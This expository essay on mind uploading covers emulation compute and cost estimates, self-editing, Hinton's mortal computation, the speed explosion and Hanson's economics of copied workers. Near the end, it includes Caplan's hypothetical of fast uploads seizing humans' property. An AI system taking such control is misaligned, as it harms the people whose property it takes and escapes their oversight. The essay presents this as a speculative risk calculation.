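Neurons are less reliable than transistors, so brains use several neurons to carry one piece of information. An upload would inherit this redundancy, but the designers of an artificial mind could leave it out and use less hardware.

An upload could travel as data. If each of Ruth's 10¹⁴ synapses took one byte, her file would be 100 terabytes. Sending it at 10 gigabits per second would take about 22 hours, roughly as long as a flight from London to Sydney, and a faster connection would reduce that time.

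### Can people upgrade their brains?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) lists ways to enhance a living brain: genes, drugs, surgery, education, implants and better tools. He doesn't estimate how much each could add, but the physical limits give some idea.

Training changes the strengths of synapses. The effect can be large, and it is how Ruth became a tax lawyer, but she still has the same neurons firing at the same speeds. Drugs change the brain's chemistry and can affect how easily neurons fire. They might help a tired brain work more like a rested one, but they don't give an adult a larger cortex or much faster nerve fibres. Growing up improves the hardware more than training or drugs do. Van Blooijs and colleagues found that transmission speed roughly doubles between childhood and adulthood and keeps improving until at least the age of 30, but engineers can't repeat that doubling.

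Implants and brain-computer interfaces connect the brain to electronics that engineers can keep upgrading. The connection is the bottleneck, since today's surgical probes record only about one neuron in 860 million. An implant might let someone control a machine without moving, or supply an answer the brain couldn't work out, but the brain's own thinking still happens at the speed of neurons.

Sotala and Harri Valpola propose a more ambitious implant, the exocortex, which would connect to the brain and gradually take over the work of the cortex. They point to research on artificial replacements for the hippocampus and the cerebellum as early steps. An exocortex could add a great deal, but the more of the cortex's work it took over, the more it would resemble uploading by gradual replacement. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have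 to give up their biological core entirely.

Genetic selection or engineering would change future children but do little for anyone already alive. Each round would take a generation, and the new brains would still depend on neurons. But genetic changes might improve the quality of thinking more than these limits suggest. A brilliant mathematician has much the same kind of neurons as everyone else, so some differences in ability must come from how a brain develops and what it learns, not from speed. The claim that brains can't be upgraded is too strong. Sotala's narrower claim, that people can't upgrade them drastically, is well supported for speed and size but less certain for the quality of thought.

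### Faster thinking and better thinking

Uploads have nearly the opposite problem. More hardware could make Ruth faster at once, but nobody would know how to make her cleverer.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between a mind that does what humans do but faster, a group of minds working together, and a mind that can do things humans can't do at all. Someone thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Neither more speed nor more people would let someone understand a proof that was beyond them, unless they had lacked only time.

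Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate only makes it more like the person it copies. Machine learning looks more promising to him, since its developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. He expects emulation to help indirectly, for example by teaching researchers how brains work.

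Artificial minds may also benefit more than uploads from each new generation of chips. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains that mainstream AI chips suit large, regular batches of matrix multiplication and keep memory separate from arithmetic. Learning rules modelled on the brain typically run less efficiently on these chips because they involve scattered events and constant small updates at each unit. An upload whose synapses kept learning would probably have the same problem.

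Improving an upload's thinking would require changing the model. Bostrom suggests adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or making them more or less excitable, and observing the effects. Sotala, following Shulman, describes a larger search in which an upload makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modifies each one differently, tests them over a long period and deletes those that did not improve. This search requires a good test and a lot of hardware but no theory of intelligence, although it treats the copies as disposable.

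Better algorithms can matter more than better machines. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. But programmers had written those algorithms and could replace them, whereas nobody wrote an uploaded mind's algorithms. If human intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it, Sotala expects progress to be slow even with full access to the model.

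He also considers new mental modules, parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. One proposal is a "codic cortex" that would let a mind perceive computer code as the visual cortex lets people perceive objects. People see a blue cup as blue in yellow or red light, and a mind with a codic cortex might similarly see at a glance that two differently written programs compute the same thing. Engineers could build one into an artificial mind from the start, but they would have to connect it to an upload's existing brain without disturbing the rest.

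IEET's review of Sotala's article finds the list of digital advantages reasonably powerful but questions whether they support an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. To do so, the advantages would have to make a mind better at designing minds. Extra speed clearly helps, but more sensors or an exact memory may not.

### When a mind edits itself

An upload that could edit its own model might remove boredom and fatigue or correct a bias in its judgement, but it might also remove things it needs. Sotala's example is an upload who can't bear the stress of friends dying and gives itself the delusion that they are always alive. He calls this wireheading, where a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't, and afterwards may no longer want to be repaired.

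An edit can relieve distress without being wireheading. If Ruth reduced the intensity of her grief for a friend, she would still know he was dead and could still help his children. But she would keep leaving him messages and making plans that depended on his replies if she erased her knowledge of his death. Repeated small reductions in grief could also do harm if they left her caring less about her remaining friends.

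A less obvious danger is that an edit meant to help a mind pursue its goals could change those goals. Sotala mentions two precautions. One is to prove mathematically that an edit won't alter the mind's goals before making it. That might be possible for an artificial mind whose designers had written down its goals, but nobody could write down everything Ruth cares about. The other is to test the edit on copies of the mind first.

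Testing can't rely on the edited copy's own report, because a copy that has edited away its distress will say it feels fine whether or not the edit was safe. Someone else should judge the result, perhaps an unedited copy of Ruth or friends who know her. Ruth would also need someone else to keep the snapshot from before the edit, since the edited Ruth might see no reason to restore it.

### Mortal computation

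Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains what brains gain by not separating software from hardware. Digital computers of the same type must all behave identically, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. This lets the same model run on any of them and outlast each machine, which is why Hinton calls it immortal.

The alternative is to let a machine learn to use the quirks of its own hardware. Analog hardware computes with physical quantities such as voltages, and no two devices behave quite alike. If a learning process can adjust each device without an exact description of it, the manufacturer doesn't have to make the devices identical, and they can run on very little power. But what a machine learns this way works only on that machine. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. An analog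 computer can pass on what it has learned only by having a newer one imitate its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and describes as slow and painful.

Digital networks can also pool what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can study different data and then average the changes to their connection strengths. Uploaded copies of Ruth probably couldn't do this at first, even though each synapse in one copy would have a counterpart in the others. Engineers train artificial networks so that averaging works, but nobody knows whether averaging two sets of human memories would preserve both or ruin them.

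Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists entirely of operations from some reference set, such as a processor's instruction set, and as mortal otherwise. He argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. Some animals are presumably conscious, but they can't run programs. Any system that carries out a program must be able to carry out the program's operations, so whatever these animals are computing isn't a program.

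The last step is open to question. A simple circuit that only adds numbers can't run programs either, but a program can add numbers. Kleiner can answer that the circuit and the program get the same result by different computations. A functionalist can then say that consciousness depends on something the two have in common. Kleiner also allows that a digital computer might be able to realise a mortal computation.

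He also distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details nobody outside the machine knows. A good enough scan would supply those details, and Ruth's skills could then move from computer to computer. On the second, the hardware does something that no conventional program does, and a scan might not be enough. Even on the first reading, uploading would lose much of the saving Hinton describes, because a digital computer would have to calculate, step by step, effects that Ruth's neurons produce through their physical properties.

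## How fast could an emulated human mind run, and what would it cost?

The cost of running an emulated human mind depends mostly on how much detail a faithful emulation needs, which nobody knows. If simple model neurons are enough, running the emulation at the speed of a biological brain would take several thousand of today's AI chips and cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. If it also needs the chemistry inside each cell, it would take millions of times more computing power, and no existing machine could run it.

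### Why the estimates differ so much

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at each level of detail. A model of spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second). Adding ion channels raises this to 10²², and adding the chemicals inside the cell raises it to 10²⁵. Sotala cites 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ as the roadmap's most likely range, while Zanichelli and colleagues give its full range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

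The estimates vary because some neuron models include more detail than others. Simulating one millisecond of an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations, while a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. To represent a neuron's branches, modellers divide it into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels. Five compartments need roughly five times as much computation as one, and some models have thousands. Simulations that track individual atoms rarely cover more than a few microseconds, even on fast hardware, so Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to emulate a brain that way.

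Joseph Carlsmith reached lower numbers in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy because he estimated how much computing would be enough to do the tasks a brain does, given the right software. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹. These figures suit artificial minds better than uploads, which have to do the tasks the way one particular brain does them, even if that is much less efficient on a computer.

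### A worked example

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The range covers simple neurons and neurons with five compartments. Multiplying by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives:

86 billion × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

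(A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) This is simple arithmetic from the mouse figures, not a published estimate for humans.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. The calculations alone would need far fewer chips. Zanichelli and colleagues say a cluster of 100,000 older H100 chips can perform over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. At that speed, 26 to 340 chips would be enough.

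Rental prices vary, so the table assumes $5 per chip per hour. It also assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the cooling, and 20 watts for a brain.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Rent per hour | $22,500 | $45,000 |
| Power | 9 megawatts | 18 megawatts |
| Power compared with a brain | 450,000 times | 900,000 times |

In real time, the rent is also the cost of one hour of experience. At other speeds,

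cost per experienced hour = chips × rent per chip-hour ÷ speed-up

where the speed-up is the ratio of experienced time to clock time.

The memory estimate is probably too low. If the whole 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes went to the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses, each would get 8 to 16 bytes, enough for two to four ordinary 32-bit numbers. Estimates for the whole brain go up to 1,000 trillion synapses, which would leave too little memory for even one such number per synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a cluster comparable to the one with 100,000 H100s for their more detailed model of a human brain. At 80 gigabytes each, those chips hold 8 petabytes, about three times the high estimate. However, one study found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in mice, so a primate neuron doesn't always need more memory than a mouse neuron.

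The models behind these figures also leave out hormones and other slow chemical signals, cells that aren't neurons, and the long-term changes in synapses that an upload would need to form new memories.

### Has the million-dollar upload arrived?

Sotala reports that Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough hardware for an upload some time between 2019 and 2044. The 2019 date was for a model of spiking neurons, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, that much computing costs about $30 million. Newer chips offer more computing per dollar, but not 30 times more. Memory requirements raise the cost further, since the 4,500 chips in the low estimate would cost $135 million even at $30,000 each.

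The price also depends on how precise the arithmetic must be. AI chips are fastest with low-precision numbers. The American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with the higher-precision numbers that scientists usually use, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million.

The 2019 forecast was therefore too optimistic, and the 2044 one looks optimistic too. Peak chip speeds have been tripling about every two years. If that continued and chip prices stayed the same, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the early 2030s and 10²⁵ FLOP/s around 2060, but few hardware trends last that long.

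### Memory and the links between chips

Arithmetic speed that triples every two years grows about 240-fold in a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the speed at which chips read memory has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, or about 10-fold per decade. The capacity of the links between chips has grown 1.4-fold every two years, or about fivefold per decade. Engineers call the resulting gap the memory wall.

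Memory speed limits brain models because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. The processors in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, each have 32 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 4 terabytes per second from it, so reading all of it once takes 8 milliseconds. Brain simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If the model filled the fast memory and the software updated every synapse at every step, the processor would have to read all of it 10,000 times per simulated second, which would take 80 seconds even if the arithmetic took no time.

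Event-driven software avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Human neurons in recordings often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, so most synapses would need updating a few times a second instead of 10,000 times. The mouse figures in the worked example seem to depend on this saving, because updating 100 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second would take at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, several times the high estimate. But the method suits Hodgkin-Huxley neurons poorly, because their voltages and channels change continuously, and it saves less when many neurons fire at once.

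Spikes must also travel between chips. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the traffic in a human-sized model on LineShine. Each of the program's processes sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of only 357 bytes. Messages that small would use about 4% of a link's capacity, because links work best with packets of several kilobytes.

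Their software groups spikes heading the same way into larger packets. It also sends spikes while the computer works on something else. It can do this because the brain is slow, so a spike in the model isn't due at its destination until, on average, 76 time steps after it is fired.

If engineers could solve these problems, uploads would become much cheaper to run. In the worked example, more than 95% of the chips' arithmetic capacity would go unused. If data moved fast enough to use all of it, the same machines could run Ruth 26 to 170 times faster than real time, and an hour of her experience would cost roughly $130 to $1,700.

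### The largest simulations so far

Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of the LineShine supercomputer. The program sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1.1% of those nodes' theoretical peak.

To save memory, the software doesn't store most details of its synapses. It recalculates each connection when needed, using a formula that produces random-looking but repeatable numbers. This works because the model's wiring is statistical, but Ruth's synapses hold what she has learned, and no short formula could regenerate them. The Digital Twin Brain, the earlier model with 86 billion neurons, took a similar shortcut. Golosio and colleagues note that it doesn't store information about individual synapses.

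Their own software does store each synapse, so it is a better guide to the cost of an upload. They put about 2.5 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte chip, or at most 25 bytes per synapse, and ran the program on up to 1,024 chips. At that density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 40,000 chips and 2.5 petabytes, close to the high estimate above. Golosio and colleagues project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network with that many synapses and 20 billion neurons.

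Other large models show how far hardware has been from real time:

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex | About 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | About 32 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | About 15 |

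The Digital Twin Brain ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports 65 seconds of computing per simulated second when neurons fired seven times a second on average. At 30 times a second, it took almost twice as long. The whole simulation could run only as fast as its slowest chip. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) attributes the slowness to the size and speed of memory and the links between chips, not to a lack of arithmetic capacity. If the machine in the worked example also ran 65 times slower than real time, an hour of Ruth's experience would cost $1.5 million to $2.9 million.

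The mouse cortex model has far fewer neurons but much more detail in each. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications built it with American colleagues, and the university (2025) says it covers 86 connected brain regions. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, it tracks voltages and the flow of ions in many compartments of each neuron while the cortex is at rest. The figure of 32 seconds per simulated second is less certain than the others because it comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

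A human brain has roughly 4,000 times as many synapses as this model, even at the low estimate of 100 trillion. Scaling up the hardware in proportion would take more than half a billion of the same nodes, and the simulation would still run 32 times slower than real time. Simulating 86 billion simple neurons is therefore weak evidence about whether a computer could run 86 billion detailed ones.

### How much faster than life?

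If engineers get Ruth's upload running in real time, Amdahl's law limits how much they can speed it up by adding processors. If processors can share only 99% of the work, the program can't run more than 100 times faster, no matter how many they add.

That hundredfold speed-up is relative to one processor. An H100 with unlimited memory would take about 340 seconds to simulate one second at the high estimate, so a hundredfold speed-up would reduce this to 3.4 seconds, which is still slower than real time. To reach 1,000 times real time, the proportion of the work that can't be split among processors would have to be less than about 0.0003%. Brain models divide up well. When Feng and colleagues used more nodes for a model of fixed size, they got 94% of the ideal gain in speed. But that doesn't show that the gains would continue up to 1,000 times real time.

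Delays between nodes also limit speed. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds per hop. If nodes had to exchange spikes after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, the hop alone would limit an upload to about 93 times the speed of a biological brain. Engineers could raise this limit to about 930 times by putting closely connected neurons on the same node, so that the only spikes crossing between nodes were those that take at least a millisecond of simulated time to reach their targets.

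Faster links would help until the speed of light became the limit. At a million times biological speed, a one-millisecond delay in the brain becomes a billionth of a second. Light travels only 30 centimetres in that time, so a very fast upload would need a very small computer.

A fast upload would find the rest of the world slow. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so an upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would wait what felt like 67 seconds for a message to cross that distance, and at least as long again for a reply. A question that took a human ten seconds to ask would seem to last nearly three hours. Fast uploads would probably work mainly with others on nearby machines, and slow down to talk to everyone else.

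### Heat

Running Ruth faster doesn't have to use more energy per hour of experience, but it releases that energy in less time. If her upload used 9 to 18 megawatts in real time, running it at 1,000 times that speed with the same efficiency would require 9 to 18 gigawatts, about the output of 9 to 18 large nuclear reactors. Since fast uploads also need compact computers, engineers would have to remove the heat from a small space.

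Physics allows much more efficient machines. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. If each arithmetic operation erases 100 bits, the minimum power needed for the high estimate of about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 0.1 watts, far below the brain's 20 watts.

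Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, matters more if an upload needs chemical detail. An emulation that takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s to run in real time would need at least about 3 megawatts, roughly 150,000 times what a brain uses, because a digital computer has to calculate the chemical reactions that happen naturally in cells. Engineers could get below 3 megawatts only with colder machines or with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

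### The speed explosion

Fast uploads could also design faster computers. Chalmers traces the idea of a "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a short version that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose digital researchers take two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year on the clock, the one after that six months, and so on:

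2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky's argument implies that computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but he thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speeds far beyond those of human brains. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

The argument assumes that all the work speeds up with the researchers' thinking. Sotala mentions one obvious bottleneck, the time needed to build the computers. Workers have to put up factories, wafers take months to process, and engineers have to test the finished chips. Suppose that 18 months of the original two years are thinking and the other six are physical work that doesn't speed up. The thinking time still shrinks towards zero, but each doubling takes at least six months. Ten doublings would take about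 eight years, compared with four in the original argument and 20 at the old pace.

Amdahl's law also applies to research. If half the work is physical and doesn't speed up, progress can at most double its pace. If three-quarters of the work speeds up, progress can become at most four times faster. That would be a dramatic change, but it would be steady exponential growth, not an explosion. Faster robots could shorten some of the physical work, but they couldn't speed up every chemical process in a chip factory.

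The argument also assumes that uploads speed up in proportion to their chips. If the links between chips remained the bottleneck and kept improving 1.4-fold every two years, an upload's speed would double only about every four years, even if building factories caused no delay. Digital researchers would have to speed up those links as well as the chips.

Cost would also be an obstacle at the start. Today's chips improve through the work of a large industry, and at the rents in the worked example, employing 10,000 uploaded engineers in real time would cost $225 million to $450 million an hour. A speed explosion could begin only after uploads had become thousands of times cheaper, and human engineers or other kinds of AI would have to achieve most of that reduction.

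## What would copyable workers do to wages and growth?

At the rents in the worked example, an uploaded tax lawyer would cost $22,500 to $45,000 an hour, so clients would keep hiring humans. If a human lawyer earns $50 an hour, uploads would have to become 450 to 900 times cheaper to compete on price. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about this scenario since 1994, expects that wages would then fall until they cover little more than the cost of the computer, while the world's total wealth grows faster than ever before.

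### From one lawyer to a million

Hanson's example was an uploaded contract lawyer, but the same reasoning applies to Ruth. Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of her. Ruth would keep her house, her friends and her job, and the copy would start with nothing. Ruth doesn't much care whether she has a double, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends partly on what the copy could earn.

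Suppose tax lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an upload's computer, power and space cost $5,000. Ruth, an uploaded tax lawyer, would think life worth living on $10,000. A copy of Ruth could borrow the price of her computer, repay the loan from her wages and still live far above that minimum. Lenders would profit, so they would offer more loans. Each new copy would compete with the existing lawyers and push the wage down, until it reached $10,000 and Ruth refused to make any more. By then there would be more tax lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of Ruth, and many human tax lawyers would have lost their work.

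The outcome would be the same even if most uploads refused to live on so little. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing ones, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. If another upload, Tom, would accept $6,000, lenders will finance copies of Tom. Hanson therefore expects the population to descend mainly from the few early uploads who would work for the least, and he expects investors to look for such people. He doesn't think uploads would become as poor as possible, because families of copies that multiplied recklessly would run out of money, and those that lasted would spend on skills and leisure when that was profitable.

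A shortage of tax lawyers among human workers lasts for years because people have to grow up and study. If no upload had learned a trade, human jobs in it would be safe only until somebody lent an upload the money to learn it, since that upload could then be copied. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers because early uploads would lack good bodies.

### The wage formula

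In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson lists what an upload's wage would have to cover:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

The hardware cost includes renting and running the computer. The premium is the extra pay needed to get two productive uploads to compete for the same kind of job.

Suppose it costs $1 million to train one upload in a new branch of tax law. Spread over 10,000 copies, that adds $100 to the cost of each, and over a million copies it adds $1. If hardware costs $5,000 a year and the premium is $400, each of the 10,000 copies would earn $5,500 in the first year, including its $100 share of the training cost. That wage includes almost nothing for the decades of upbringing and study that account for most of the cost of producing a human lawyer.

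The premium depends on competition. If Ruth were the only upload who knew tax law, whoever controlled her copies could charge almost as much as a human lawyer. Once Tom had trained too, each could undercut the other. Hanson (2000) agreed in a mailing-list post that the price of labour falls to the cost of hardware and energy only "once there is enough competitive entry". In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

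Hanson points out that uploads living in such poverty need never be hungry, ill or cold, and that a beautiful virtual home would cost little compared with running their brains.

### How total wealth could grow while each copy got poorer

Machines have so far raised most people's wages because, although a machine replaces the person who did its job, it also makes related jobs more valuable. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives the example of the mass-produced car, which lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised that of machinists and designers. He expects uploads to be different. He pictures all tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. For centuries the sea has crept up a slope. Uploads would have nearly the same abilities as people in most jobs, so most jobs would sit on a wide plateau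 just above the waterline, and a small further rise would be enough for machines to take them over.

Hanson turned this into a formal model, which he announced in 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and later revised as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. World output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ, where *L* = *H* + *U*

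Here *H* is human labour and *U* is labour by machines that can replace humans. While such machines are too expensive to build, *U* is zero, computers only assist people, and wages rise with output per person. Once a machine worker is as good an investment as an ordinary computer, investors start building them, and wages then fall along with the price of computers.

The steady growth rate *g* of output in either phase is

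*g* = (*t* + *h* *n* + *c* *d*) ÷ (1 − β − *c*)

where *t* is the growth of general technology, *n* the growth of the human population and *d* the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weight *h* measures how much output depends on human labour, and *c* how much it depends on computers. Hanson sets β at 0.5, *t* at 1% a year and *n* at 1.5%, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes *d* about 34.7%. Before the change, *h* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.02:

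(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3% a year

Afterwards, computers take over labour's whole weight, so *h* is zero and *c* is 0.27:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45% a year

If the economy went from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months, and the faster phase lasted ten years, output would grow about 90-fold. Each worker's wage would fall 32-fold, along with the price of computers. Total wages would grow as much as output, so the number of workers would have to grow about 2,900-fold. Workers could live on the lower wage because the cost of the computers they run on would have fallen just as much.

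These figures depend heavily on the inputs. If the cost of running an upload halved only every four years, about the pace at which the links between chips have improved, the same equation gives a doubling time of 2.8 years. In another version of Hanson's model, where technology improves with experience, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. An equation that sensitive is a poor guide to the actual speed of growth. Hanson's basic version supports the more modest conclusion that growth speeds up a great deal when factories can produce workers.

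The paper also cites Hanson's projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. He warned that the projection was very uncertain, and 2025 passed without any such change.

### A month instead of 15 years

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses an economic doubling time of one month, far shorter than the 18 months in his growth model. He gives several reasons to expect fast growth, and a commentary from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, explains the main one. Today, people can invest their profits in more machines but not in more people, so each additional machine adds a little less than the one before. If machines can do the people's work, this decline stops. Hanson adds that computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and that a larger computer industry would improve its products faster still. He doesn't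 think running uploads at high speed would itself add much to growth.

The figure of one month comes from two rough calculations. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimates that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. Each new era grew roughly 60 to 250 times faster than the last. He concludes that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But speeding up growth 60 to 250 times would cut a 15-year doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. To double every week, the economy would have to grow about 780 times faster.

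The other calculation is about a 3D printer that can make roughly half of its own parts in three days. The printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took just as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, quotes this passage in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* and calls the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the growth rate.

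| Basis of the estimate | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Industrial era so far | About 15 years |
| Twice today's growth rate, which would amaze Caplan | 7 to 8 years |
| Hanson's model, some jobs reserved for humans | 27 months |
| Hanson's model, no such jobs | 18 months |
| Past changes of era | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Self-copying printer | 1 to 5 weeks |

Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources and any essential task that uploads do badly and humans would have to do at their usual pace. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming and industry. Obstacles delayed those eras but didn't prevent them, and the first country to clear the obstacles might soon dominate the world. Caplan answers in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that growth this fast would hit an accelerating series of bottlenecks.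 He thinks one in a million would be generous odds for monthly doubling, even if uploads existed.

Growth has jumped before, as Hanson says, but two jumps are a tiny sample. The physical obstacles also look severe. If a wafer of chips takes three months to process, an economy that doubles monthly grows eightfold before the wafer is finished. Human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output, monthly doubling would bring it to that level in just over 13 months. Better hardware could postpone that limit, and Hanson expects the era of uploads to last only a year or two. His one-month doubling time is therefore best read as a guess about a short burst of growth. Caplan's odds are no better founded, since he derives them from a general distrust of spectacular predictions.

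Scott Alexander's *Book Review* quotes Hanson as expecting the book's analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. According to the Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?*, he told a 2023 workshop that the era could begin within the next century.

### What humans would live on

If uploads can do every job for less than it costs to feed a person, human wages fall below what humans need to live. Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. According to the Niskanen Center commentary, yoga tapes haven't replaced yoga instructors and seem to have increased demand for them. In Hanson's model, human wages could keep rising with the economy if owners of capital continued to spend a fixed share of their income on services from real people. People without such jobs would have to live off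 property they own.

Humans would own nearly all the wealth at the start. Hanson expects land and shares in the right companies to gain value about as fast as the economy grows. At the model's 45% a year, $10,000 would become about $900,000 in ten years if the owner reinvested all the returns, but people with no assets would get none of these gains.

In 1994 Hanson argued that most people who didn't upload would get richer, provided they held about the same mix of assets and enough of the uploads' wages went to repay loans. Today's workers don't meet the first condition. Hanson says most wealth is people's ability to work, which would lose its value. People who own little else would be in trouble, including young people who haven't had time to save, tenants living from one pay cheque to the next, and borrowers who would lose their wages but still owe their debts. A homeowner could lose too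 if all her savings were in a house that was of no use in the new economy. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that uploads might mainly offer to help them become uploads too.

Hanson advised readers to diversify, and suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. He also preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the money going to those who lost out. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) similarly proposes giving displaced workers a small share of the extra output. If output grew 90-fold, 1% of it would nearly equal the world's entire previous output, so the tax could be low. But copies who earn only their running costs couldn't pay it, so the burden would fall on their employers and on the owners of hardware and land. Hanson concedes that, counted per copy,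 such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

Caplan thinks Hanson makes the humans' position sound worse than it is, because people can own factories without working in them. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports that the two came close to agreeing that humans would live well above subsistence, while far more numerous machines would earn only enough to subsist.

But the humans would have to keep their property. Caplan calculates that if each generation of fast uploads had a 0.5% chance of seizing it, the risk would be about 40% per calendar year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. He made up the 0.5%, and he expects real uploads to be too docile to rebel, but his calculation shows how quickly a small risk per generation could add up in human time. Hanson answers that it is reasonable to hope uploads would hesitate to undermine the courts and property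 laws that protect humans, because uploads would depend on them too.

A reader commenting on Econlib in 2010 had a different worry, that a small group of owners who would soon have everything they wanted might not buy enough to keep the economy going. An anonymous wiki article, *Robin Hanson*, asks what uploads would produce apart from more uploads. In Hanson's model, any output that nobody consumes goes into new computers and factories, so owners who saved instead of spending would still keep builders employed. But the model assumes that all savings are invested, so it can't rule out a slump. It also doesn't show whether growth would make anyone better off. If the economy doubled by making computers for workers who make computers, that would depend on what those workers' lives were like.

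### Recent models of replaceable workers

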